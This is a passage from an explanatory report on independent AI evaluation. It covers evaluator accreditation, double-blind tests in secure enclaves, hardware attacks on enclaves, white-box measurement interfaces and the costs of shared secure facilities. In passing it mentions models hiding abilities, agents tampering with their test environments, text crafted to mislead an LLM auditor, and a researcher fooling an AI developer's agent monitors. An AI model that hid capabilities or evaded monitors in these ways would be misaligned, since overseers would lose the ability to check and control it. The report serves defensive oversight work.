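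Even when evaluators are independently approved, a developer can still choose the friendliest one. Common Criteria has the same weakness, since manufacturers choose their laboratories. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and using standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. A public body could also assign evaluators at random from those with the right scope. This would work for ordinary capability tests, where several firms may qualify, but perhaps not for white-box work, where only one or two might.

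The approver also needs supervision. If developers fund it or fill its board, they could set security requirements that only their preferred evaluators can meet. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Evaluators should be able to appeal the approver's decisions to a separate body.

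An approver would also hold a list of every evaluator's weaknesses, which would be very useful to a thief. It should therefore delete its detailed findings on each evaluator once that evaluator has fixed the flaws, and keep only the scope, the date and the tests the evaluator passed. The approver should also have to pass the same security examination as the evaluators with the widest scope it approves, and someone other than its own inspectors should carry it out.

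## Testing without either side seeing the other's secrets

Developers can use an approval scheme to identify evaluators they can trust with secrets, but some tests don't require either side to share its secrets. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer's model runs on the evaluator's tasks inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator can't read.

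*TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private benchmarking, describes two ways to keep each side's secrets from the other. A third party that both sides trust can host the test, or an enclave can replace the third party. The enclave is attractive because even an honest host may have careless staff. But both sides still have to trust the chip's maker, the software in the enclave and, to some extent, the owner of the building where the hardware is kept.

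### What an enclave hides and what attestation proves

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read whatever is in memory, including weights and test questions. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that in an enclave, the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. Cloud companies sell enclaves as confidential virtual machines. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, these work much like ordinary rented servers, so customers don't have to write special software.

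Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs). Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that NVIDIA's chips encrypt data moving between the GPU and the main processor, but not data inside the GPU or its own memory. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves.

Encryption hides the data but doesn't show what the software does with it, and a dishonest host could load a program that copies every task to a file. Users guard against this with attestation, a signed report from the hardware that states which software is running. Trask and colleagues describe the process:

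1. The maker burns a unique secret into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from it, and the maker publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control.
3. The user sends the enclave a random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints, the random number and a new public key. The matching private key exists only inside the enclave.
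5. The user checks the signature and the fingerprints. The random number shows that nobody has passed off an old report as new.
6. The user sends data over a channel secured with the new key, so only that enclave can read it.

A fingerprint identifies a piece of software without revealing what it does. To learn that, somebody has to read the source code, build the program from it and check that the result has the same fingerprint. Outsiders can't do this for the chip's lowest layers of software, which are closed-source, so they have to trust Intel or AMD.

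A genuine report can also describe unsafe software. If an enclave accepts remote logins, an administrator can change the code after the chip has signed the report. Enclaves for double-blind tests therefore need an operating system that doesn't allow access by remote login, keyboard or screen, and their programs must not be able to send messages out freely.

### The steps of a double-blind evaluation

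Trask and colleagues use PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, to manage the exchange. The steps are roughly these:

1. **Mock interface.** The developer supplies a stand-in that accepts the same inputs as the model and returns invented outputs. The evaluator writes its test code against the stand-in and can supply invented tasks in return.
2. **Code review and approval.** Each side submits its code and reads the other's. Nothing runs until both approve.
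3. **Attestation check.** Each side asks the enclave for a report and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects.
4. **Encrypted upload.** The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the tasks, each through its own encrypted connection.
5. **Run.** The enclave runs only the code that both sides approved.
6. **Release of results.** The results go to one side or both, as agreed beforehand.
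7. **Shutdown.** The enclave stops and the chip destroys the key to its memory.

One side has to start the enclave and pay for it. That side can also switch it off but gains no other privilege.

Code review is the hardest step because the code contains secrets too. A developer's code reveals how it built the model, and an evaluator's code may reveal how it scores answers. PySyft lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list includes operations such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, and excludes anything that sends data out of the enclave. A model's design is largely an arrangement of these operations, so the developer can hide the arrangement while the evaluator checks that no part of it can leak a task over the network.

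This check has a gap, because hidden code can still put a secret into the results. An evaluator's scoring code could write part of the weights into the last decimals of a table of scores. A table of 1,000 scores with eight free digits each could carry:

1,000 × log₂(10⁸) ≈ 26,600 bits ≈ 3.3 kB

That is negligible compared with a terabyte of weights, but it might be enough to describe the model's architecture. If both sides agree to round each score to a whole percentage, the capacity falls to about 0.8 kB.

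### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, which OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. They tested GPT-2 on five items from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions. The model and the questions were already public, so the trial put no secrets at risk and tested only the procedure. It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Uploading the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time writing, reviewing and approving the computation.

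*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) adds that Anthropic could read UK AISI's evaluation code but not its questions. The researcher proposing the test could also see GPT-2's full architecture, which no developer would show for an unreleased model.

In 2026 two evaluators ran pilot tests in which both the model's weights and the prompts were actually secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the pilots on Google's behalf on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI tested it with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's AI Safety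 Institute ran the second test, using its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. Such a test could preserve a reserve set that an ordinary API test would use up. But the 2026 setup was weaker than the 2024 trial in some respects:

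| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, private |
| Tasks | Five public biology items | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's institute |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure, which belonged to neither side | Google Cloud |
| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Could both sides review all the code? | Yes | No |

Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components would have been too much work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But they can't reproduce an individual build, because each one requires Google's private signing keys.

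### When the cloud operator owns the model

According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave's guarantees hold if the cloud provider and the chip's maker don't collude. That is a reasonable assumption for a hospital renting a server from a cloud company with which it has no dispute. In the 2026 pilots, however, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation.

Google's weights needed little protection from AVERI, which had no administrator's access to Google's machines. An ordinary locked-down server would have hidden the weights about as well. The enclave's main contribution was to hide the prompts from Google, and here AVERI had to trust Google on several points:

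- Google's uninspected code could have stored or passed on prompts.
- A build of the operating system could have differed from the published source code.
- Google's verification service could have approved a false report.

None of these requires help from Intel or NVIDIA, so the assumption about collusion doesn't cover them. *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) makes the same point about public clouds in general. Customers usually have to trust the provider for any boot software they can't read and rebuild, and they always have to trust it for the machine's identity and location.

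There is no sign that Google did any of this, and it would have had to deceive its partners deliberately. The pilots protect much better against accidents than against such deception. A prompt in an enclave doesn't pass through the company's usual debugging logs or its collections of training text, and leaks through those are probably a greater danger than deliberate deception. The setup therefore helps an evaluator a lot if it trusts the developer's honesty but not its record-keeping, and less if it doubts the developer's honesty.

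Part of the problem is fairly easy to solve. *Challenging the boundaries of CC*, by the security company CENSUS, reports validating early versions of the same family of Google machines with Intel's and NVIDIA's own attestation services. An evaluator that did this would no longer depend on Google to check Google's report. It would still need someone independent to inspect the rest of the code, perhaps a reviewer who reads it on Google's premises and publishes only the code's fingerprint.

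The two sides could also use another company's cloud, as in 2024. The developer's weights would then be on a competitor's machines, and the enclave would have to protect them as well. Hardware also limits the choice. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reported in April 2026 that Google's own AI chips (TPUs) did not yet support enclaves. A developer that normally runs its model on TPUs has to adapt it to other chips before a double-blind test.

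### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken enclaves many times. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from signs such as timing; fault injection, which disturbs a chip until it makes a mistake the attacker can use; and flaws that leak data from inside the processor. They argue that these discoveries helped enclaves on main processors mature. GPU enclaves are newer and have had less scrutiny.

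Chip makers usually respond to flaws in their software with an update. The attestation report also depends on the version of the chip's internal software, so an evaluator can detect an outdated machine and refuse to use it.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025 several research teams showed that anyone with physical access to a server can attach a cheap device between the processor and its memory and recover secrets from the encrypted traffic. Some teams recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand such attacks and that customers should keep the machines somewhere physically secure. That reply is fair to a customer worried about hackers on the internet, but it doesn't help an evaluator whose tasks are on a server in the developer's building.

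Breaking one chip may be enough to defeat this protection, because an attacker with its signing key can produce a valid report for an enclave that doesn't exist. The blog post *Move fast, make shit* points out that the cloud provider decides which machine runs each job, so the provider could send a chosen customer's job to the compromised machine. The post also mentions that Google once found a way to steal a chip's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) said it was unclear how well current chips would resist a determined attacker and that new ones might be necessary.

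Evaluators and developers should therefore treat an enclave as one of several layers of protection. The room holding the machines still needs locks, cameras and a record of who touched them, and the person with the key should preferably work for neither side.

### How much slower an enclave is

Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%, citing a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the chips. They didn't measure it in the pilots. NVIDIA has since reported minimal overhead on its newer Blackwell chips too. Other measurements vary widely. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) tested the older generation, which includes the H100. Phala, another enclave vendor, tested Blackwell, as did Verma and Drean. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports results for an evaluation that reads a model's internals.

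| Measured by | Task | Cost of the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* | Typical queries, Hopper | Below 7% in most cases |
| Phala | Generating text, Blackwell | 13–22%; up to 25% for some model types |
| Verma and Drean | Generating text, Blackwell | About 1% with adapted software; about 30% to over 100% without |
| Verma and Drean | Training, both generations | 18–32% less work per hour |
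| McCann-Sayles and Verma | Recording activations, Hopper | 33–38% |

The variation has a simple cause. Calculations inside the GPU run at full speed, but every exchange with the main processor has to go through encryption and an extra copying step. Verma and Drean found that giving a Blackwell GPU one instruction took 7.4 microseconds normally and 26 in an enclave. If a model needs 1,000 instructions to produce a token, the added delay is:

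1,000 × (26 − 7.4) µs ≈ 19 ms per token

Software normally avoids most of this by recording the whole sequence of instructions once and replaying it with a single command. Tools that copy out activations interrupt the replay, so the processor has to issue the instructions one by one again. In one comparison by McCann-Sayles and Verma, an ordinary run outside an enclave took 0.445 seconds. Recording activations raised this to 1.567 seconds, and doing so inside an enclave raised it to 2.168. The recording tool added about 1.1 seconds and the enclave about 0.6. The tool's designers could avoid much of its delay by interrupting the replay only at the layers the evaluator wants to see.

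Few evaluators would give up a test because of these delays. With an overhead of a third, an automated test that takes three days would take four. Fine-tuning would take up to 47% longer, since a machine that does 32% less work per hour needs 1 ÷ 0.68 times as many hours. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, which is consistent with what happened in the 2024 trial.

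### Measuring a model's internals without releasing its weights

The pilots protected only black-box tests. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes extending enclaves to tests of a model's internals. The design is meant for problems that black-box tests can't reliably find, such as abilities a model hides or hazardous knowledge that its developer only partly removed.

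The design consists of the enclave, a standard interface that lets the evaluator request measurements of what happens inside the model without ever receiving the weights, and a controlled exit that checks and limits what leaves.

McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a closely related architecture by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank where Alejandro Tlaie works on enclave-based evaluation. Its interface offers four kinds of measurement or intervention:

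- Activation capture records the model's intermediate values.
- Representation steering changes them. If *a* is a layer's activations and *v* is a direction linked to some concept, the interface replaces *a* with *a + kv* and the evaluator watches how the answer changes as *k* grows.
- Expert-routing analysis applies to models made of many specialised parts, only a few of which process each token. It shows which parts the model used.
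- Input gradients show which words in the prompt most affected the answer.

With these, an evaluator could repeat experiments like Anthropic's on evaluation awareness. The interface would have to withhold either the inputs or the outputs of each weight matrix, so that nobody could calculate the weights. The exit can limit how much information leaves over the whole engagement, so that an evaluator can't extract a secret piece by piece through many small requests. It could also release only a conclusion, such as how accurately a simple classifier detects deception from the activations.

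*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* also offers three ways to deploy the system, each dividing trust differently, so that more developers will agree to take part. Much of that division depends on who hosts the machines. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that either party or a third-party provider can host an enclave:

| Host | Whose secrets depend most on the hardware | Main advantage |
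|---|---|---|
| Developer | The evaluator's tasks | The weights never leave the developer's premises |
| Evaluator | The developer's weights | The developer can't tamper with the machine |
| Third party | Both | Neither side has physical access |

Developers will probably insist on the first arrangement for their newest models, because losing the weights would do far more harm than losing a set of tasks. The second is hardly realistic for a small evaluator, because it would need a guarded data centre. The third suits both sides if they can agree on who runs it.

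According to the design, enclave hardware is ready for production use, but the measurement interface still has to be built and tested. It recommends a limited pilot facility. Pour Demain has begun this work. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs on Tinfoil's platform and recorded activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from UK AISI. This shows that the tools work together in an enclave, but because anyone can download GLM-5.1's weights, it doesn't show that they would protect a secret model from an evaluator determined to copy it.

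### An auditor in a box

A fixed program can't answer some questions. Judging whether a developer redacted a report fairly, for example, requires somebody to read the original. A proposal called the auditor in a box would give this job to an open-weight language model inside an enclave. Both sides sign a plan that specifies the data, the questions, the model and the form of the answer, and the enclave runs only that plan.

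In the proposal's demonstration, a user submits her chat messages, and a company may ask only what share of them concerns work. The enclave checks that the question fits the plan, the model sorts the messages, and the company receives only the totals.

The same method could ease the conflict over zero data retention. The developer would encrypt an evaluator's prompts with a key that only the enclave holds, then store them. The model in the enclave could search weeks of prompts for a series of jailbreak attempts, but the developer's employees could not read them. The evaluator would still depend on the enclave's hardware to keep the prompts secret for as long as the developer stored them.

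A plan can limit the answer to yes or no, so that no more than one bit of information leaves per run, even if someone tricks the model. But bits add up over many questions. If a model's internal width is a whole number up to 20,000, an evaluator could find it by repeatedly halving the range, which would take at most 15 questions because 2¹⁵ = 32,768. The plan therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

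The language model is another weak point, because the party under audit supplies the text it reads. Anyone can download the same model and practise until they find wording that misleads it. The proposal is to choose one of several models at random for each run. Wording that fools one model out of three would still succeed a third of the time. Requiring all three to agree would be safer but would triple the computation and produce more disputes. Under the proposal, a party can appeal a dispute inside the enclave and submit further evidence without showing it to the other side. A public log records failed appeals, so outsiders can notice someone who keeps trying new wordings.

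The enclave also can't verify that it received all the data. A developer could remove the worst transcripts and run the plan honestly on the rest. The proposal therefore relies on embedded evaluators, who would connect the check to the company's real systems and return regularly to confirm it is still connected. The existing prototype runs sample plans in a real enclave, but visitors can sign in as either party and read both sides' data, and nobody with a reason to break it has tried.

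### Large models, agents and what results reveal

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least:

10¹² bytes ÷ (80 × 10⁹ bytes per GPU) = 12.5, so 13 GPUs

A typical server holds eight GPUs, so the model needs two servers, and the enclave has to cover the connection between them. Trask and colleagues call this the next milestone. Verma and Drean report that even within one server, Hopper GPUs in confidential mode exchange data without encryption. Somebody with physical access might therefore intercept a large model's activations as they pass between GPUs. Blackwell chips encrypt these links. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could reveal how a model works, and that researchers still had to deal with this. Beers and Toner's 2025 claim that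 the basic research problems of scaling up were already solved therefore seems too optimistic.

Enclaves are poorly suited to testing agents. A double-blind test protects both sides' secrets by restricting what the software can send out, but an agent in a hacking test needs computers to attack and tools to download. The evaluator can put copies of the targets and tools inside the enclave, or in a second enclave with a restricted connection to the first. This also keeps the agent away from real companies' computers. But the host can't see into the enclave, so any live monitor has to run inside it, and both sides have to agree on what it may report and to whom.

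Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could catch an agent that tampers with its own test environment, because the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. That works only if the enclave keeps measuring its software during the run. A report from the start of the test does not cover later changes, as their example of an administrator with remote login shows.

Enclaves also don't prevent misuse of the results. An evaluator that receives complete answers could use them to train a model that imitates the developer's, and the developer can't watch for suspicious prompts because it can't see the prompts. The two sides can agree beforehand to limit the number of answers, or have an automated monitor in the enclave look for suspicious prompts. Neither measure is enough for a helpful-only model, so the developer still has to check who the evaluator's staff are.

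Developers can exploit results too, without seeing a single task. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tested 27 private variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best. Take a secret test of 100 tasks on which every variant has a true score of 30%. Chance alone gives each result a standard error of:

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.6 points

If the variants' errors are independent, the best of their 27 scores will average around 39%, about two standard errors too high. An evaluator can prevent this by limiting the number of runs and publishing all the scores.

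Users also need to know whether the model the company sells is the one that passed the test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of attested results that users can check against the system they are using. For this to work, the developer would also have to serve the model to customers from enclaves. Anthropic has at least studied serving models this way, and its *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written with Pattern Labs, covers design principles and security risks for such systems.

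Developers so far use much less of this technology than they could. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place. Beers and Toner argue that developers can no longer treat security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. The 2026 pilots support this argument for a small model and a black-box test. But in every double-blind test so far, the developer could stop the test by refusing to approve the evaluator's code. Beers and Toner therefore want laws requiring companies to allow important research.

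## Shared facilities for small evaluators

A secure enclave still needs a guarded building and staff to watch the network, check what leaves and respond when a key goes missing. A government institute can pay for all this, but a firm of five people can't, and it may need the enclave for only a few weeks a year. Firms that share the cost of one facility can each get better security than they could buy alone. But they also depend on whoever runs the facility, and one mistake by the operator can compromise the security of every firm that uses it.

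### What small evaluators have to spend

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. UK AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. METR employed about 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research 15 to 20.

Smaller organisations publish little about their budgets. A third-party profile, Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, puts METR's operating budget for 2025 at about $8.2 million. AVERI wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff over two years and had raised $7.5 million by January, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Its target works out at:

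$13 million ÷ (14 people × 2 years) ≈ $464,000 per person per year

This covers all of AVERI's costs, not just pay. Evaluators have to offer high salaries because, as METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes has written, they compete directly for staff with the companies they assess. If a firm with similar costs spends an extra $464,000 a year on security, it can employ one fewer person.

Most of the money comes from donors and developers. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from them. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and another of $600,000 for computing in July. An evaluator funded this way can afford a good deal of security while the grants last, but it has to pay for a secured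 building every year.

### The cost of a secured site, alone and shared

Certification is the best-documented cost. The US defence department estimated in its 2024 rule on CMMC, its security scheme for contractors, that a small company would spend $104,670 over three years on an outside Level 2 assessment and the related paperwork. That is about $35,000 a year, excluding the cost of putting the 110 required controls in place.

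Secure rooms are harder to price. Builders of rooms for classified work in the United States commonly quote several hundred dollars to more than $1,000 per square foot, so a 500-square-foot room could cost half a million dollars.

Monitoring costs more than either because attackers don't keep office hours. A week has 168 hours, and an employee works about 34 of them once holidays and illness are taken into account:

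168 ÷ 34 ≈ 5 people to keep one chair occupied day and night

A five-person firm would have to double its staff to monitor its own network. The table combines these prices with assumptions about pay and hardware to give an illustrative yearly budget for a site that could host a large model.

| Fixed cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring day and night | Five people at $150,000 | $750,000 |
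| Two servers with eight GPUs each | $600,000 over three years, plus $50,000 a year for power and repairs | $250,000 |
| Certification and attack tests | $35,000 for the assessment, $85,000 for outside attackers | $120,000 |
| Guarded room | $500,000 over ten years, plus $30,000 a year for upkeep | $80,000 |
| Total | | $1,200,000 |

Each evaluator also has costs that it can't share, such as its own laptops, staff checks, travel and a part-time head of security. If *F* is the fixed cost, *n* the number of members and *v* a member's own cost, each member pays:

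yearly cost = F/n + v

With *F* at $1.2 million and *v* at $90,000, the result is:

| Members | Yearly cost for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1,290,000 |
| 2 | $690,000 |
| 5 | $330,000 |
| 10 | $210,000 |
| 20 | $150,000 |

A five-person firm that spends as much per person as AVERI planned to has a budget of about $2.3 million. It would spend more than half of that on a site of its own, but 9% as one of ten members sharing a site. Most of the saving comes from the first few members. Growing from ten members to twenty saves each member only another $60,000, and it makes the facility more crowded and more attractive to attackers.

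This comparison overstates the saving from sharing, because few small firms would hire five people to watch a network. They would pay a security company that watches many clients at once, which is already a form of sharing. If that service cost $100,000 a year, a firm on its own would pay $640,000, and each member of a ten-firm facility would pay $145,000. The saving is still large, but less than half the first estimate.

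Sharing saves even less on computing, because anyone can rent GPUs by the hour. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, 16 GPUs for three weeks would cost:

16 × 504 hours × $3 ≈ $24,000

A tenth of the facility's servers would cost $25,000 a year. Shared servers are worth that price only if the developer insists on guarded machines or the members run many tests. A firm that only sends prompts to a developer's API would waste money by joining, because it needs neither the servers nor the room. The facility best suits firms that occasionally want white-box access, hold hazardous tasks or investigate incidents.

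### Four kinds of site

Evaluators can share a site without owning it. The table compares four arrangements by who controls physical access, administrator accounts and encryption keys, who could see an evaluator's tasks, and who can turn an evaluator away.

| Site | Who holds the keys | Who could see the tasks | Who can refuse entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | The developer | The developer | The developer |
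| Government institute | The institute | The institute's administrators | The institute, perhaps because of nationality or a missing clearance |
| Member-owned consortium | A manager whom the members appoint | The manager's staff, and other members if the separation fails | The members, under their own rules |
| Commercial host | The host | The host's administrators | The host, through its contract or its prices |

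In all four cases, enclaves can hide tasks from administrators, but whoever controls the building can still attack the hardware. The developer can also refuse to supply the model in each case unless a law or contract requires it to, so an evaluator admitted to a consortium's facility may still have no model to test.

Working on the developer's premises is the cheapest option for the evaluator, and some tests can only be done there. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's agent monitors with modest effort. No outside facility could have hosted that test, because the monitors protect Anthropic's internal systems. But an evaluator with three clients has to work in three places under three sets of rules, and each client can end its arrangement.

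A government site can afford strong security and has no product to sell, but guests may not control their own tests there. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint tests that an international network of government institutes published in 2024 and 2025. In each, the institutes that led the test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, but according to the published records, the lead institutes ran them. Of the four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya's didn't run models.

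This division of labour may have affected the quality of the results. In the third test, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but the scoring tools belonged to the lead institutes. Adan and colleagues can't show that the division caused the errors, or that Kenya wanted a different role. Canada, a much richer country, also had no documented part in running models. Still, a shared facility should let members bring their own scoring code and start their own runs. Otherwise, members may have access to secure computers but be unable to use them to check the host's conclusions.

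A commercial host can open sooner than a consortium and spread its costs over customers outside AI evaluation. However, its largest customers may be AI developers, and a developer could buy the host. Evaluators can ask for a contract clause that lets them leave with their data if the host's ownership changes. Enclaves reduce how much evaluators have to trust the host's staff.

A member-owned consortium gives evaluators the most say. A possible starting point is the AI Evaluator Forum, which began in December 2025 with eight members, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND. All eight are in the United States or the United Kingdom. They set it up to agree on standards, not to run a facility. They also differ greatly in size. RAND could probably build its own site, and in a consortium it might have to subsidise the others.

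Evaluators can also share tools without sharing a site. METR has open-sourced Hawk, its platform for running many tests in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. Hawk saves other evaluators from building their own platform, but it doesn't give them a guarded room or people to monitor the network.

### The 2023 consortium proposal and later pilots

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the best-known plan for a consortium of evaluators, proposed an organisation to coordinate evaluators, developers and governments. It would set standards quickly, advise regulators and certify evaluators for particular kinds of risk. It wouldn't carry out inspections itself, and the plan didn't include a shared secured building.

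The proposal's most useful idea was to have the consortium assign evaluations instead of the developer, so that developers couldn't shop for a lenient evaluator. Several evaluators would test a frontier model according to their strengths, and each would recommend approving or rejecting it. The consortium might also hide which evaluator had rejected a model, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubted that this would work in a field where everyone knows everyone else.

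They suggested that members with a conflict of interest, such as developers, could belong to the consortium without the right to vote on standards. This rule would also suit a shared facility, where developers could advise on how to protect their models but wouldn't decide which evaluators to admit.

They also listed ways the consortium might fail. Members might join to learn from others while contributing little, or the organisation might become a lobby group. It might also depend too heavily on one member to survive that member's departure. In the cost model, if two of three members each pay $200,000 of the $1.2 million and the third leaves, the remaining two have to find another $800,000. A facility should therefore keep a reserve and require long notice from members who want to leave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested that the consortium could start small, with a few willing evaluators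 and at least one developer.

Later work has tested parts of a shared facility separately. The joint government tests showed that institutes can divide up an evaluation, while Pour Demain's trial and the double-blind pilots with Google tested the enclaves. None of these projects has shown that competing evaluators can share one site for years, with secret models from several developers.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers now broadly agree that secure infrastructure can allow deeper outside scrutiny with limited loss of security. That agreement doesn't settle who should own a shared facility, and older schemes in other fields offer more evidence on ownership.

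### Research data centres and SafePods

Government statisticians hold tax records, health records and other personal data that researchers want to study. The US Census Bureau opened its first research data centre in Boston in 1994. The network, now called the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, has more than 30 sites, mostly at universities. The universities pay much of the running cost, often as members of a regional consortium.

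Researchers work at terminals in a locked room while the data stay on the government's servers. Before they start, they swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking it can lead to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Staff check every result for information about individual people or companies before releasing the result.

These centres have made sensitive data available at many universities that could never have held it themselves, but approval has often taken months. That would be far too slow for an evaluator that gets a few weeks with a model before release. Foreign researchers generally need to have lived in the United States for three of the past five years. The Census Bureau must also find that any project using its own confidential data will benefit its programmes, and a developer with a similar power could reject any test that might embarrass it.

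Britain's SafePods reduce the need to travel. A SafePod is a small prefabricated room with one desk, a controlled door and a camera, and there are more than 20 in universities around the country. It stores no data. The researcher connects to a data centre elsewhere, whose staff decide who may use the data and which results may leave. Evaluators could copy this design cheaply for reading confidential documents or transcripts. But each data owner still applies its own approval rules, even though the rooms are standard. A SafePod also secures only the room the researcher works in, so it would not help contain an AI agent running on a server elsewhere.

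Many of these data centres follow the Five Safes, a set of questions that originated at Britain's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. They adapt well to AI evaluation:

| Rule | Question about statistical data | Question about an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Does the test need this material? |
| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Have the named testers passed their checks and training? |
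| Safe settings | Does the room prevent misuse? | Has anyone tried to break out of the sandbox or into another member's files? |
| Safe data | Could less detailed data answer the question? | Would fewer layers of activations or redacted logs be enough? |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify someone? | Could the export reveal weights, tasks or an unfixed flaw? |

The last question is much harder for AI. A statistician can apply a rule of thumb, such as requiring every number in a table to describe at least ten people, but nobody has an equally simple rule for how many activations are safe to export. A facility for white-box tests would need output checkers who understand the models, and such people are scarce and expensive.

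### Classified workspaces and hosted systems for contractors

Small defence companies have a problem similar to that of small evaluators. They need an accredited room for classified work but may not have enough of that work to justify building one. Some now rent space in a shared room, which spares each company the half-million dollars in the earlier example and months of construction.

Renting a desk doesn't give a company access to classified material, though. Its staff still need clearances, and the company generally needs a government sponsor to get one. New firms often complain that they can't win classified contracts without a clearance or get a clearance without a contract. Evaluators could end up in the same position if the shared facility admits only firms that a developer has invited, and developers invite only firms that already have a secure site. The facility could avoid this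 by admitting any evaluator with the right approved scope, even if no developer has agreed to work with it yet.

Small contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information can use a hosted system instead of building their own. The US Army has piloted one, called NCODE, and commercial providers sell others. The provider runs the servers and meets many of CMMC's 110 requirements for the contractor. A written table lists which side is responsible for each requirement.

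The contractor remains responsible for its own people and devices, and still has to be assessed on the requirements it handles itself. No hosted system can stop an employee from retyping a secret into an ordinary email. AI evaluators should copy the written table of responsibilities. In the Irregular case, such a table would at least have shown who was responsible for checking the network settings.

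### Fewer breaches, but larger ones

Suppose that ten evaluators each run their own site, and each site has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. A well-funded shared site might reduce that chance to 2%. The average number of evaluators exposed each year would be:

ten separate sites: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

one shared site: 10 × 0.02 = 0.2

The shared site looks better on average. It also makes a year without any breach much more likely, since there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent sites fails. But when the shared site fails, all ten members lose their secrets at once, whereas ten separate sites would almost never fail together unless they had a common weakness.

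Which risk is worse depends on how developers respond. If one evaluator of ten suffers a breach, developers can turn to the other nine, but if all ten do, developers may stop sharing sensitive material with outsiders altogether, which would leave nobody independent to test the next models.

The 2% figure is also too low if a shared site attracts more attempts at theft. A state agency that would ignore a five-person firm might spend months trying to break into a building that holds ten firms' secrets and several developers' models. If this raised the shared site's risk above 5%, the shared site would expose more evaluators on average than separate sites would, even with its better guards.

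Walls between the members limit the damage. Let *q* be the chance that an intruder who has reached one member's files also reaches those of any other given member. The average number exposed each year is then:

0.02 × (1 + 9q)

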